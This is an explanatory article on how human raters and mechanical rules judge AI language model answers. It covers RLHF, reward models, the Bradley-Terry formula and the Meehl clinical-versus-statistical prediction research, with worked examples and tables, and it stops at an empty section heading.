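# When human raters are worse than simple rules at judging model answers

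## What are people asked to do when they judge a model's answer?

Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train and test them partly on people's judgments of their answers. These people, called raters, labelers or annotators, usually read one or two answers and give a holistic judgment, which is an overall verdict reached without a fixed procedure for combining the considerations. The alternative is a mechanical rule, such as a weighted sum, a checklist total or a suite of software tests, which always gives the same verdict for the same inputs. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, mostly on forecasts about people, and the rule has usually done as well as the expert or better. Whether the same holds for model answers depends on what raters do and on what counts as the right verdict.

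### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. They usually shouldn't, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. The model being trained writes two answers. Answer A is warm and well organized, and tells the user that a few days of ibuprofen with food should be fine. Answer B is short and blunt, warns of bleeding, and sends the user to a doctor or pharmacist. A rater sees both answers and picks one. This choice is called a preference judgment.

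Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a model to give answers that people will probably prefer. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preferences and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers. Finally, they train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

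The interface raters use varies between developers, as Lambert describes. In an early one at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raters conversed with the model and chose between two possible replies on an eight-point scale that did not allow ties. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, allows ties. Many chat products collect only a thumbs up or down on a single reply. When raters record how much better one answer is, developers commonly discard that and keep only which answer the rater preferred. Meta used the size of the preference to train Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

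The rater's choice shows only which of the two answers they judged better. If both answers had wrongly called ibuprofen harmless, the rater could still have picked one, and the record would look the same.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Developers fit it to many choices with a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

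P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Say a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose A. Suppose the rater chooses B, which the model gave a probability of 0.27. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 1.31. If the rater had chosen A, the penalty would have been 0.31. Training then adjusts the model to narrow the gap between the two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, identifies this as logistic regression on differences in score.

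The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the prediction, so a score of 1.5 does not mean that an answer is good or safe. Lambert also cautions that the formula is "not a law of nature". It assumes that each answer has one hidden strength and that raters' choices are noisy readings of it, but people may not behave that way. Their preferences drift and change with framing, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Preferences also have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one number.

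Once fitted, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters. The language model writes new answers, and training makes the kinds that score high more likely. No person has to read these answers. If the raters tended to pick answers like A because they were warm, the reward model can give warm answers higher scores even on questions that no rater saw.

### Other ways to grade

A rater can also give each answer an overall score, typically from 1 to 5. Olivier Sibony, who studies decision-making, argues in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that comparing gives more consistent judgments than scoring. Two managers may mean different things by a "four" and still agree on which of two employees is better with people.

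With model answers the advantage is less clear. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers, with two people on each pair. The annotators judged each pair both by choosing the better answer and by scoring the answers separately, at different times. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for which answer was better was 0.40 when annotators chose directly and 0.38 when the researchers inferred the preference from the scores. The same person's two verdicts on a pair matched only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a verdict. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which probably reduced agreement, but the two formats may well measure somewhat different things.

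A rubric splits the verdict into written criteria, which are scored separately and then added up using fixed weights. Lambert reproduces one for a request a museum curator might make for five obscure artifacts to exhibit. Some of its criteria require little more than counting, such as whether the response lists exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Others, such as whether the response conveys intrigue, depend largely on the grader's judgment. Another template in the book, for science questions, gives desirable features weights of 1 to 5 and common mistakes a weight of −1 or −2. A rubric for the warfarin question might award 5 points for stating the bleeding risk, 3 for referring the user to a professional and 1 for a friendly tone. Answer B would then beat answer A by 8 points to 1, no matter how charming the grader found A.

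For some tasks, an automatic test is enough to judge an answer. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known answer, run code against a set of tests, or check that every sentence of a poem about a goldfish starts with the letter g, as required in one of Lambert's sample prompts. Developers use such checks to build preference pairs without raters, marking the answer that passes as the preferred one. Nobody has a test of that kind for the warfarin answers, except perhaps a search for the word "bleeding".

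The last option is to use a model grader, a language model that scores or compares answers. Developers can give it any of the tasks above, from choosing between two answers to checking one against a rubric. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are high in noise and low in bias, and model data the reverse. He reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage despite the higher price, and that model graders have to be checked against human labels.

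### Two things that "simple rule" can mean

A rule can replace the person entirely, as a test suite does, or it can take over only the last step, combining the person's separate observations into one verdict. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), the psychologists' review of the older research, counts both as mechanical because it defines the term by how the data are combined, not by where they come from.

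In a 1928 parole study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 objective factors in a prisoner's record were favorable, such as the nature of the crime and the number of previous offenses. A clerk could have done this. Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy had 30 items, drawn from the social history and a psychiatric examination. The items were weighted and added mechanically, but collecting them took more than a clerk. One was the duration of the psychosis, and another was whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character, which a psychiatrist had to judge.

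A rubric filled in by a doctor is like Wittman's scale, because a person makes the observations and a fixed rule combines them. A finding that rules beat holistic judgment may therefore mean only that developers should collect the doctor's observations one at a time and combine them with a formula, not that the doctor is dispensable. A model grader that gives an overall verdict doesn't fit well as either a rule or holistic judgment, since it runs on a computer but nobody has fixed in advance how it weighs different considerations.

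### Reliability, validity, bias, noise and calibration

Suppose five people rate answer A for medical soundness on a scale from 1 to 10, and the right score is 3. They write 7, 8, 6, 8 and 6. Their average is 7, which is 4 points too high, perhaps because the answer is so well written. That shared error in one direction is bias. The scatter of their scores around their average is noise, and here it is small, with a standard deviation of about 0.9.

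If the same five people had written 1, 5, 2, 6 and 1, their average would be exactly 3, so the scores would have no bias but a good deal of noise, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. The average squared error of a single rating equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. This is 16 + 0.8 = 16.8 for the generous scores and 0 + 4.4 = 4.4 for the scattered ones, so the generous scores are much further from the truth even though they nearly agree with each other.

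Reliability is how much repeated judgments of the same answer agree, whether they come from different raters or from one rater a month apart. Validity is how closely judgments track the quality they are meant to measure, and it takes many answers to establish. The generous scores look reliable but, if the pattern holds on other answers, not very valid. High validity requires high reliability, but high reliability does not guarantee high validity (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2025). Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a case from television research. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked so hard to get its coders to agree about violence that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

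A bias harms training only when it favors some answers over others, such as by giving warm ones 4 extra points. If the five raters instead added 4 points to every answer, the order of the answers would stay the same, and so would the differences between their scores, which are all the Bradley-Terry formula uses.

Calibration is how closely a rater's stated confidence matches the share of their judgments that are correct. One of the five raters may be 90% sure that answer A is safe to follow. If this rater is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 judgments made with that confidence will be correct, so one wrong judgment doesn't show poor calibration.

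Sibony defines noise as *unwanted* variability, so not all disagreement between raters is noise. Kraus and Kroll arrange rating tasks on a scale. At one end are counts and other surface facts, where a rater who disagrees has made a mistake. At the other end are judgments such as whether a remark is sexist, which depend on the rater's background and beliefs and may have no single right label. The warfarin question involves both kinds of judgment, and a single vote for A or B mixes them. Raters who disagree about the bleeding risk can't all be right, but raters who disagree about whether B is too curt may each be reporting their own taste correctly.

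### What counts as the right verdict

All the arithmetic about bias depended on knowing that the right score was 3. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* illustrates this with a shooting range. Someone looking at the back of a target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, can see whether a team's shots are scattered but not whether they are off center. Similarly, a developer can measure how much raters disagree without knowing which answer is better, but needs some standard of truth to show that the raters are worse than a rule.

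For open-ended answers, that standard is hard to find. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare rubrics with preferences on legal work in *JudgmentBench*, and observe that each way of grading is itself a definition of quality. Scoring one by its agreement with the other therefore assumes that the other is right. Agreement among raters does not show that they are right either, since they may all be responding to the same surface cues. Researchers therefore use four kinds of standard instead.

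The cleanest way to test a judge is to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and see which the judge picks. But this works only where someone can check the answer, and an evaluation built this way risks covering only the part of a skill that is easy to measure, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes as a failure of content validity. The answer key can also be wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) built one from expert votes on 25 pairs of chatbot answers. It counted each tie as half a vote for each model, so one vote for a model plus one tie made that model the "true" winner. When model graders disagree with such a key, either may be wrong, and no check for logical consistency will catch a mistake that everybody shares.

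Research on prediction usually checks forecasts against later outcomes, such as whether a parolee reoffends. When advice is judged this way, the result depends a lot on luck. Many people who took ibuprofen because of answer A would come to no harm, but that would not make it a good answer. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in court, where a strong brief can lose because of bad facts and a weak one can win because the law was on its side. The outcome measure may also be contaminated. In Wittman's study, the psychiatric staff made the forecasts, and a staff meeting later judged how the therapy had gone. Grove and Meehl suspect that this inflated the psychiatrists' score.

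In a third approach, researchers deliberately produce better and worse answers, for instance by using a weaker model or, as in JudgmentBench, different prompts. They then test which grading method recovers the intended order. This avoids the circularity but tests only the differences the researchers thought to create, so a method could pass and still miss flaws that turn up in ordinary use. An answer meant to be worse may also turn out better.

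The remaining option is an expert with more knowledge or more time than the ordinary rater. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an elaborate version, in which tenured scholars and journalists who have covered their subject for decades label the answers, a senior expert settles disagreements, and some disputes go to a larger group. The choice of raters matters a great deal. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) recounts a 2021 study in which experts and crowdworkers, paid online raters without special training, scored the same summaries. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. Agreement within each group would not have shown which group to trust, because it was 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.41 among the experts in their first round, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts did not reach 0.71 until a second round.

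Experts disagree among themselves too, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats this disagreement as something to understand about subjective evaluation rather than as noise in the data. Disagreement persists even when the procedure is careful. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 recorded runs by AI agents, without seeing any automated verdict. They disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the runs and had to settle these in a meeting, with a written reason for each label. Even whether the agent had complied with a written policy was comparatively hard to agree on.

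The way researchers combine experts' ratings can also tilt a comparison. A grader tends to look better when compared with the average of several people than with one person, because the average is steadier. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 had outdone people at judging contested items in software work, including how well programmers' notes explain why they changed the code. On that task, the model's lead shrank once a person held out from the group was scored against the group's pooled ratings, as the model was.

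## What did research on experts and simple formulas find?

### The parole study

Grove and Meehl know of no comparison between experts and a formula that is older than Ernest Burgess's parole study of 1928. Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board and thought that a formula could be fairer and less political than the board's discretion. His count of favorable factors, out of 21, was unweighted, so having held a job counted for as much as the type of offense. Schuessler reprints Burgess's results for 1,000 men:

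| Favorable factors | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

The violation rate rises at every step, from one man in 68 to 19 men in 25. One can turn the tally into a yes-or-no forecast by predicting success for everyone with at least ten favorable factors. Of the 603 men in that group, 520 (86%) kept their parole. Of the 397 with fewer than ten, 202 (51%) violated it.

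Prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the hit rates of two of them:

| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's tally | 86% | 51% |
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| The other psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

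Neither psychiatrist beat the tally on either measure, even though both could call a hard case uncertain and the tally made a prediction for every man. Grove and Meehl describe the study somewhat differently, with three psychiatrists and 3,000 men, 1,000 from each of three prisons. In their account, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists had access to all 21 factors, though nobody knows how many they considered.

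These hit rates are less informative than they look because they depend on how readily the forecaster predicts a violation. If we predict violation only for men with fewer than seven favorable factors, 69% of the predicted violators are actual violators, instead of 51%, but the tally identifies only 76 of the 285 actual violators, instead of 202. So the psychiatrist who was right only 30% of the time may have been a poor judge of prisoners, or may just have been quicker to call a man dangerous. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) likewise says that in medical diagnosis, rules and doctors probably differ because they set different thresholds, and that which is preferable depends on the benefits and harms of each kind of result.

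Overall accuracy can mislead too. With the cutoff at ten factors, the tally is right about 722 of the 1,000 men, but a forecaster who predicted success for everybody would have been right about 715. The tally is more useful than that forecast because it separates men with a 2% risk from men with a 76% risk, which a parole board would surely want to know.

### Meehl's question

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By "clinical" he meant any specialist's holistic judgment, not only a doctor's. His main contribution was to separate how people collect information from how they combine it. A formula using test scores may beat a psychologist using interview notes only because test scores carry more information. Meehl therefore wanted the formula and the specialist to use the same data and differ only in how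 they combined it.

In practice, the clinicians often had more information than the formula. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted freshmen's grades from an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors had both, plus personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form about the student's background, and an interview. For women the two methods were about equally accurate, with correlations between predicted and actual grades of 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counselors. For men the equation did better, at 0.45 against 0.35. The extra information does not seem to have improved the counselors' predictions.

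Wittman's scale for electroshock therapy outperformed psychiatric staff by a much wider margin. Across the five grades of outcome that Grove and Meehl list, from full remission to no improvement, the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients and the staff for about 45%. The data don't easily explain the staff's lower accuracy, since much of the scale's input came from psychiatric judgments.

Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a patient will improve. Recht emphasizes that Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

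Some critics objected to any use of group statistics to judge an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of doing so. In his view, the delinquent will either reoffend or not, and someone who knew all the causes could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied in 1952 that if every patient were unique in this sense, a doctor could learn nothing from earlier patients. Grove and Meehl imagine a dictator forcing a prisoner to play Russian roulette, with a choice between a revolver holding one live round and a revolver holding five. The prisoner would be foolish to ignore the odds, even though he will play only once.

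### Counting the studies

Meehl's book provoked many more comparisons. William Grove later combined them in a meta-analysis, which he and Meehl summarized in 1996 and he and four colleagues published in full in 2000. It covered 136 English-language studies, from the 1920s on, with 617 separate comparisons. The studies predicted human behavior or matters of health, such as diagnoses, bankruptcies and success in training. A study qualified only if the formula used the same information as the clinician or part of it. In most studies the clinician had more information, so any unfairness in the data favored the clinicians.

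Some studies reported hit rates and others correlations, so Grove converted both to a common scale and took the median difference within each study as its result. He counted a difference of at least 0.1 on this scale as a clear win. A formula must therefore be right 60% of the time to clearly beat a clinician who is right 50% of the time. The conversion stretches the scale near its ends, so a formula needs only about 95% to clearly beat a clinician who is right 90% of the time.

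By this measure, the formula clearly won in 64 studies, the clinician clearly won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. Formulas therefore clearly won in 47% of the studies, though the full publication gives a range of 33% to 47%, depending on the analysis. This share depends heavily on the cutoff for a clear win and on whether each study or each comparison counts once. Grove and Meehl call their cutoff somewhat arbitrary, and a stricter one would turn some wins into ties. A single study of personality tests by Lewis Goldberg contributed a disproportionate share of the 617 comparisons because it tested so many formulas against novices and experts. The average advantage is a better guide than the share of wins because it doesn't need a cutoff.

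Grove and Meehl argue that ties between experts and a formula should count in the formula's favor because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that reaching a decision in a Veterans Administration case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. A formula only offers this advantage if it already exists or is cheap to build.

Grove had hoped to find areas in which clinicians do better, but the eight studies that favored them had no obvious feature in common. He and Meehl attribute those results to chance and to the extra information clinicians often had. They may well be right, although eight studies are too few to reveal much of a pattern. The clinicians' experience and years of training made little difference to how they compared with the formula. In a 1996 preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus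 Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies had "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way".

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies, and the most stringent part of their analysis used 48 results. Recht reports that 52% of these favored statistical methods, 38% were about equal and 10% favored the clinicians. Using a formula improved accuracy by 13% on average. Many of the studies must also be in Grove's collection, so the two meta-analyses are not independent.

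Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, looked at hiring and university admissions. Their 17 studies contained 25 separate samples. They matched the information on the two sides as closely as they could, and never let the formula use anything the expert couldn't see. They also left out formulas whose inventors had picked the ingredients after seeing which ones worked. The average correlations between prediction and outcome were:

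| Outcome | Formula | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and many had more information than the formula. Kuncel and colleagues describe the formula's advantage in predicting job performance as an improvement of more than 50%, which is correct for the ratio of the two correlations (0.44 and 0.28). But those correlations account for only about 19% and 8% of the variation in performance, so both methods left most of it unexplained.

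The size of the advantage is also somewhat uncertain. A formula fitted to one group of people partly fits chance patterns in that group, so it predicts less well for the next. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formulas lost their lead on two of the five outcomes but never fell behind. But they could not correct for errors in measuring the outcomes, which probably makes the gaps look smaller than they are.

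The near tie on other academic results comes from only three studies, with holistic predictions for 161 students. In one of them, from 1964, faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with the outcome, against 0.54 for a weighted sum of test scores and grades. That is a wide margin, but the ratings covered only 38 students, too few to conclude much from. Without that study, the holistic average would drop from 0.46 to about 0.38.

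### Evidence since 2020

The most serious recent challenge comes from medicine. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with statistical models at predicting patients' outcomes. They looked mainly at discrimination, or how well predictions separate patients who go on to have the outcome from those who don't. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a patient who has the outcome received a higher risk estimate than one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors.

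Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no statistically significant difference, 31 favored the model and 35 favored the doctors. This is very different from Grove's 64 to 8, though the counts aren't strictly comparable because Grove required a difference of a certain size and this review required statistical significance. Doctors who examine a patient may also notice things that a model has no input for, and a model built in one hospital may do worse in another. The review rated 39 of its 41 studies as having a high risk of bias, so it is weak evidence that doctors now do better than formulas. Still, Meehl's result evidently doesn't guarantee that the published model a hospital uses will beat its doctors.

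The models were better calibrated in the four studies that compared calibration. A poorly calibrated doctor may correctly rank one patient as sicker than another but give both a risk of death twice as high as it should be. A rater choosing between two answers only has to rank them, and the doctors ranked patients about as well as the models did.

Evidence on predictions about offenders, the subject of Burgess's study, still favors formulas over human judgment. An earlier overview by Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues had found the existing evidence weaker than commonly believed. None of the systematic reviews they examined had compared risk assessment tools directly with unstructured judgments. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws in their methods. Many had used court or administrative decisions instead of asking people for predictions.

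The team therefore registered a plan for a new review of direct comparisons only. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgments. The result held after the team allowed for the risk of bias, and across different populations and settings. This is probably the best current evidence for Meehl's view, because the researchers fixed their plan in advance and compared the two methods directly.

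### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose an actuarial table gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies on a Friday night. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. The table has no entry for broken legs, but anyone can see he will stay home. An expert may know many facts of this kind, each too rare for a formula to include. Grove and Meehl point out that together these facts may affect many cases.

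Meehl's answer was that the exceptions must be scored like any other prediction. An expert who says "this one is different" is making a forecast, and we can count how often such forecasts come true. For yes-or-no outcomes, the arithmetic is simple. Where expert and formula agree, they are right equally often. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree in a share d of all cases, and the expert is right in a share h of those, then

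expert's accuracy − formula's accuracy = d × (2h − 1)

The expert is more accurate than the formula overall only if h is more than one half. Suppose the expert departs from the formula in 200 of 1,000 cases (d = 0.2) and is right in 80 of them (h = 0.4), while the formula is right in the other 120. The expert's overall accuracy is then 4 percentage points lower than the formula's. Since experts rarely do better than formulas overall, Grove and Meehl conclude that experts tend to be wrong when they depart from the formula.

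This doesn't show that experts are bad at spotting broken legs. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that most disagreements may arise because the expert weighs the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, rather than because of special facts. Suppose that 20 of the 200 disagreements involved real broken legs and the expert was right in 18 of them, but in only 62 of the other 180. The total is still 80, so the expert is still less accurate than the formula. But if the expert followed the formula in just those 20 cases, they would lose 18 correct predictions and gain 2, which would make them even less accurate. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement, and considered this an important question for research. Whether people do better when they start from a formula's prediction and may override it is a separate question, and the answer depends on when they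 choose to override it.

Grove and Meehl also explain why the original example is so persuasive. Everyone can verify that the professor is in a cast and knows that a cast makes it hard to go out. But a parole board that senses remorse in a prisoner may be wrong about the remorse and about whether remorse prevents crime.

The same test is useful for model answers. Suppose an answer gets full marks on the rubric for the warfarin question but then suggests aspirin for the knee in the meantime. Aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, so a rater who notices this has found something very like a broken leg, because anyone can read the sentence and the danger is well established. A rater who rejects an answer because it "feels evasive" may be right too, but we would need a record of such rejections to learn how often.

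### Why averages favor the formula

Recht explains Meehl's result mathematically. He argues that Meehl set up the contest so that a statistical rule was almost bound to win, because there were only a few possible outcomes, both sides got the same machine-readable data, and the better average score won.

Suppose a forecaster knows only how many favorable factors each of Burgess's prisoners had. Of the 88 men with exactly ten, 30 (34%) violated parole. The forecaster can't tell these men apart, so must give them all the same prediction. If the prediction has to be yes or no, the best choice is to predict success for everyone, which is right for 58 of the men. If it is a probability, a common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a violation counts as 1 and a success as 0. A forecast of 0.34 for each man gives an average penalty of about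 0.225, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and about 0.245 for a forecast of 0.2. The group's actual violation rate gives the lowest average penalty of any single forecast.

The same reasoning works for every group at once. Let x stand for the data on a person, n(x) for the number of people with those data, N for the total number of people, q(x) for the share of the group who had the outcome, and p(x) for the prediction. S is any scoring rule fixed in advance. The average score is then

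S_avg = Σ (n(x)/N) × [q(x) × S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x)) × S(p(x), 0)]

where the sum runs over all the groups. Each bracket contains only its own group's prediction, so one can find the best prediction for each group separately. Apart from the scoring rule, the only thing it depends on is q(x), which is a rate of past or future events, and therefore a statistic. This holds for any scoring rule S. Recht calls the result "metrical determinism", because the choice of how to score predictions already determines the best way to make them. He sees it as the reason for Meehl's remark that "always the actuary will have the final word".

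The argument also depends on the future resembling the past. The best rule uses the rates among the people whose outcomes we are trying to predict, and a forecaster has to estimate those rates from earlier cases. Recht notes that statistical rules often become outdated, and that some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their value within years.

Recht's comparison also excludes the broken-leg case, because it requires the clinician and the formula to have the same data. A clinician who sees the cast has information that the table lacks. If the table included casts, a formula fitted to it would predict that people in casts stay at home.

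Even with identical data, the proof shows only that some statistical rule is at least as good as any expert, not that the rule somebody has built is that good. With 21 yes-or-no factors there are about two million possible records, and Burgess had at most 3,000 men. He couldn't calculate a rate for each record, so he pooled all the men with the same number of points, whichever factors had earned them. An expert who understood how the factors interact could in principle have beaten his formula. Experts rarely beat even crude formulas, but this is an empirical finding, not a matter of definition. Part of the explanation is that people apply their own principles inconsistently. Recht's argument is also compatible with the medical evidence, since a published model can be far from the best possible rule for a particular hospital's patients.

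Recht opposes leaving all such decisions to formulas. He warns that professionals who defer to them too much lose their expertise, and adds that a doctor or judge may consider benefits that no score measures. Someone facing a decision usually cares more about what happens to them than about the average outcome.

### From parolees to open-ended answers

A rater choosing between answers A and B seems to face the kind of question Meehl had in mind, since there are only two possible verdicts. Whether Recht's argument applies depends on what the verdict is meant to predict.

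The argument applies quite well to predicting which answer raters will choose. There are many recorded choices to predict, and developers score the reward model by its average penalty. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic penalty they use is lowest on average when the forecast matches the true frequency, so if 73% of raters would choose A, the best forecast is 0.73. With enough data, a reward model should therefore predict raters' choices better than most people could. But accurate predictions don't show that the raters chose the better answer, because a model can also accurately predict a mistake that raters share.

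If the aim is to identify the better answer, there is often no agreed outcome like those in parole records, so there is no q(x) to estimate and no best prediction to derive from it.

The data are a problem too, though a smaller one than in Meehl's day. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed medical records, and that more kinds of data are becoming machine-readable. A chatbot's answers already are. But long answers are almost never identical, so each would form its own group, with no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Someone has to decide which features make two answers similar enough to group together. For the warfarin question, these might be whether the answer mentions bleeding and whether it recommends seeing a pharmacist. Choosing the features well requires medical knowledge, and a bad choice will group safe answers with dangerous ones.

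Averages can also mislead when a few mistakes are much worse than the rest. Suppose one grading method makes 50 harmless errors of taste in 1,000 comparisons, and another makes 10 errors, each of which approves advice that could kill someone. The second method is more accurate, at 99% against 95%, but few hospitals would want it. A developer can fix this by giving dangerous errors a much larger penalty. Recht's proof still holds because it works for any scoring rule, but it doesn't determine how large that penalty should be.

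Some parts of a rater's work meet Meehl's conditions. A program can check a mathematical result, and a pharmacist can check whether an answer mentions bleeding. For these narrow questions, the parole studies are a fairly good guide. For the overall quality of an open-ended answer, they are a reason to test formulas against raters, but we can't use them to predict which will do better.

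## Why can a simple rule beat the expert it was copied from?

Burgess needed parole records to build his tally, and nobody has comparable records for most open-ended answers. But one can also fit a formula to an expert's past judgments without knowing which were right. This model of the judge often predicts the truth better than the expert does, even though all its information about the truth comes from the expert. Psychologists call replacing the expert with the model "bootstrapping", a term with a different meaning in statistics. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, proposed using linear models to find out what corn judges had in mind.

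### The lens model

The usual explanation starts from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In his account, a judge sees only indirect signs, called cues, of the thing being judged, as if looking at it through a lens.

With model answers, quality is hidden and the cues are features of the text. Suppose a pharmacist rates 200 chatbot answers about combining drugs. For each answer, an assistant records whether it names the main risk, whether it refers the user to a professional, how long it is and how warm it sounds. Suppose we also know each answer's true quality, perhaps from specialists who spent hours assessing it. We can then fit two weighted sums of the same cues, one to predict true quality and the other to predict the pharmacist's ratings.

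The pharmacist's accuracy, r, is the correlation between the ratings and true quality. According to the lens model equation, in the form Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964,

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- Re is the correlation between true quality and the sum that predicts it. It is high if a simple rule using these cues can capture most of what makes an answer good.
- Rs is the correlation between the pharmacist's ratings and the sum that predicts them. It is high if the pharmacist sticks to the same weights from one answer to the next.
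- G is the correlation between the two sums. It is high if the pharmacist weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave out. It is positive if answers that the pharmacist rates above their usual weights also tend to be better than their cues suggest.

The derivation is short. Put true quality and the ratings on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and split each into a predicted part and a leftover:

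true quality = Re·t + √(1 − Re²)·u

rating = Rs·j + √(1 − Rs²)·v

Here t and j are the predictions of the two sums, and u and v are the leftovers, all on the same scale. Regression makes the leftovers uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with t and j. If we multiply the two lines and average over the answers, the only products that remain are t times j, which averages G, and u times v, which averages C.

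Let Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.7, G = 0.9 and C = 0.1. The pharmacist's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.55. The model of the judge applies the pharmacist's weights identically every time, so it has no leftover and its accuracy is G·Re = 0.72. It is much more accurate than the pharmacist because it drops v, which is mostly noise in this example.

To beat the formula, the pharmacist would need 0.504 + 0.428·C to exceed 0.72, which requires a C above about 0.50. Their departures from their usual weights would therefore have to correlate above about 0.50 with whatever the cues miss about quality. That is a demanding standard, but a more consistent pharmacist, with an Rs of 0.95, would need a C of only about 0.19.

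Rs may be low because the pharmacist was tired, or because they noticed something that no weighted sum of these four cues can express, such as a warning that a later sentence cancels. We need C to tell these apart, because noise pulls C towards zero and real insight raises it. Calculating C requires some measure of the truth.

Researchers can also fit the same kind of sum to a model grader. *JudgeProfile* (2026) predicts each grader's choice between two answers from its judgments of separate attributes. Each grader's priorities were very stable, with a split-half reliability of at least 0.91 for the fitted weights, but they differed between graders, whose weights correlated at only 0.61 on average. The sums predicted about 82% of the graders' choices. This doesn't show that the sums judge better than the graders, because the study measured only how often the two agreed.

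### Clinicians against their own formulas

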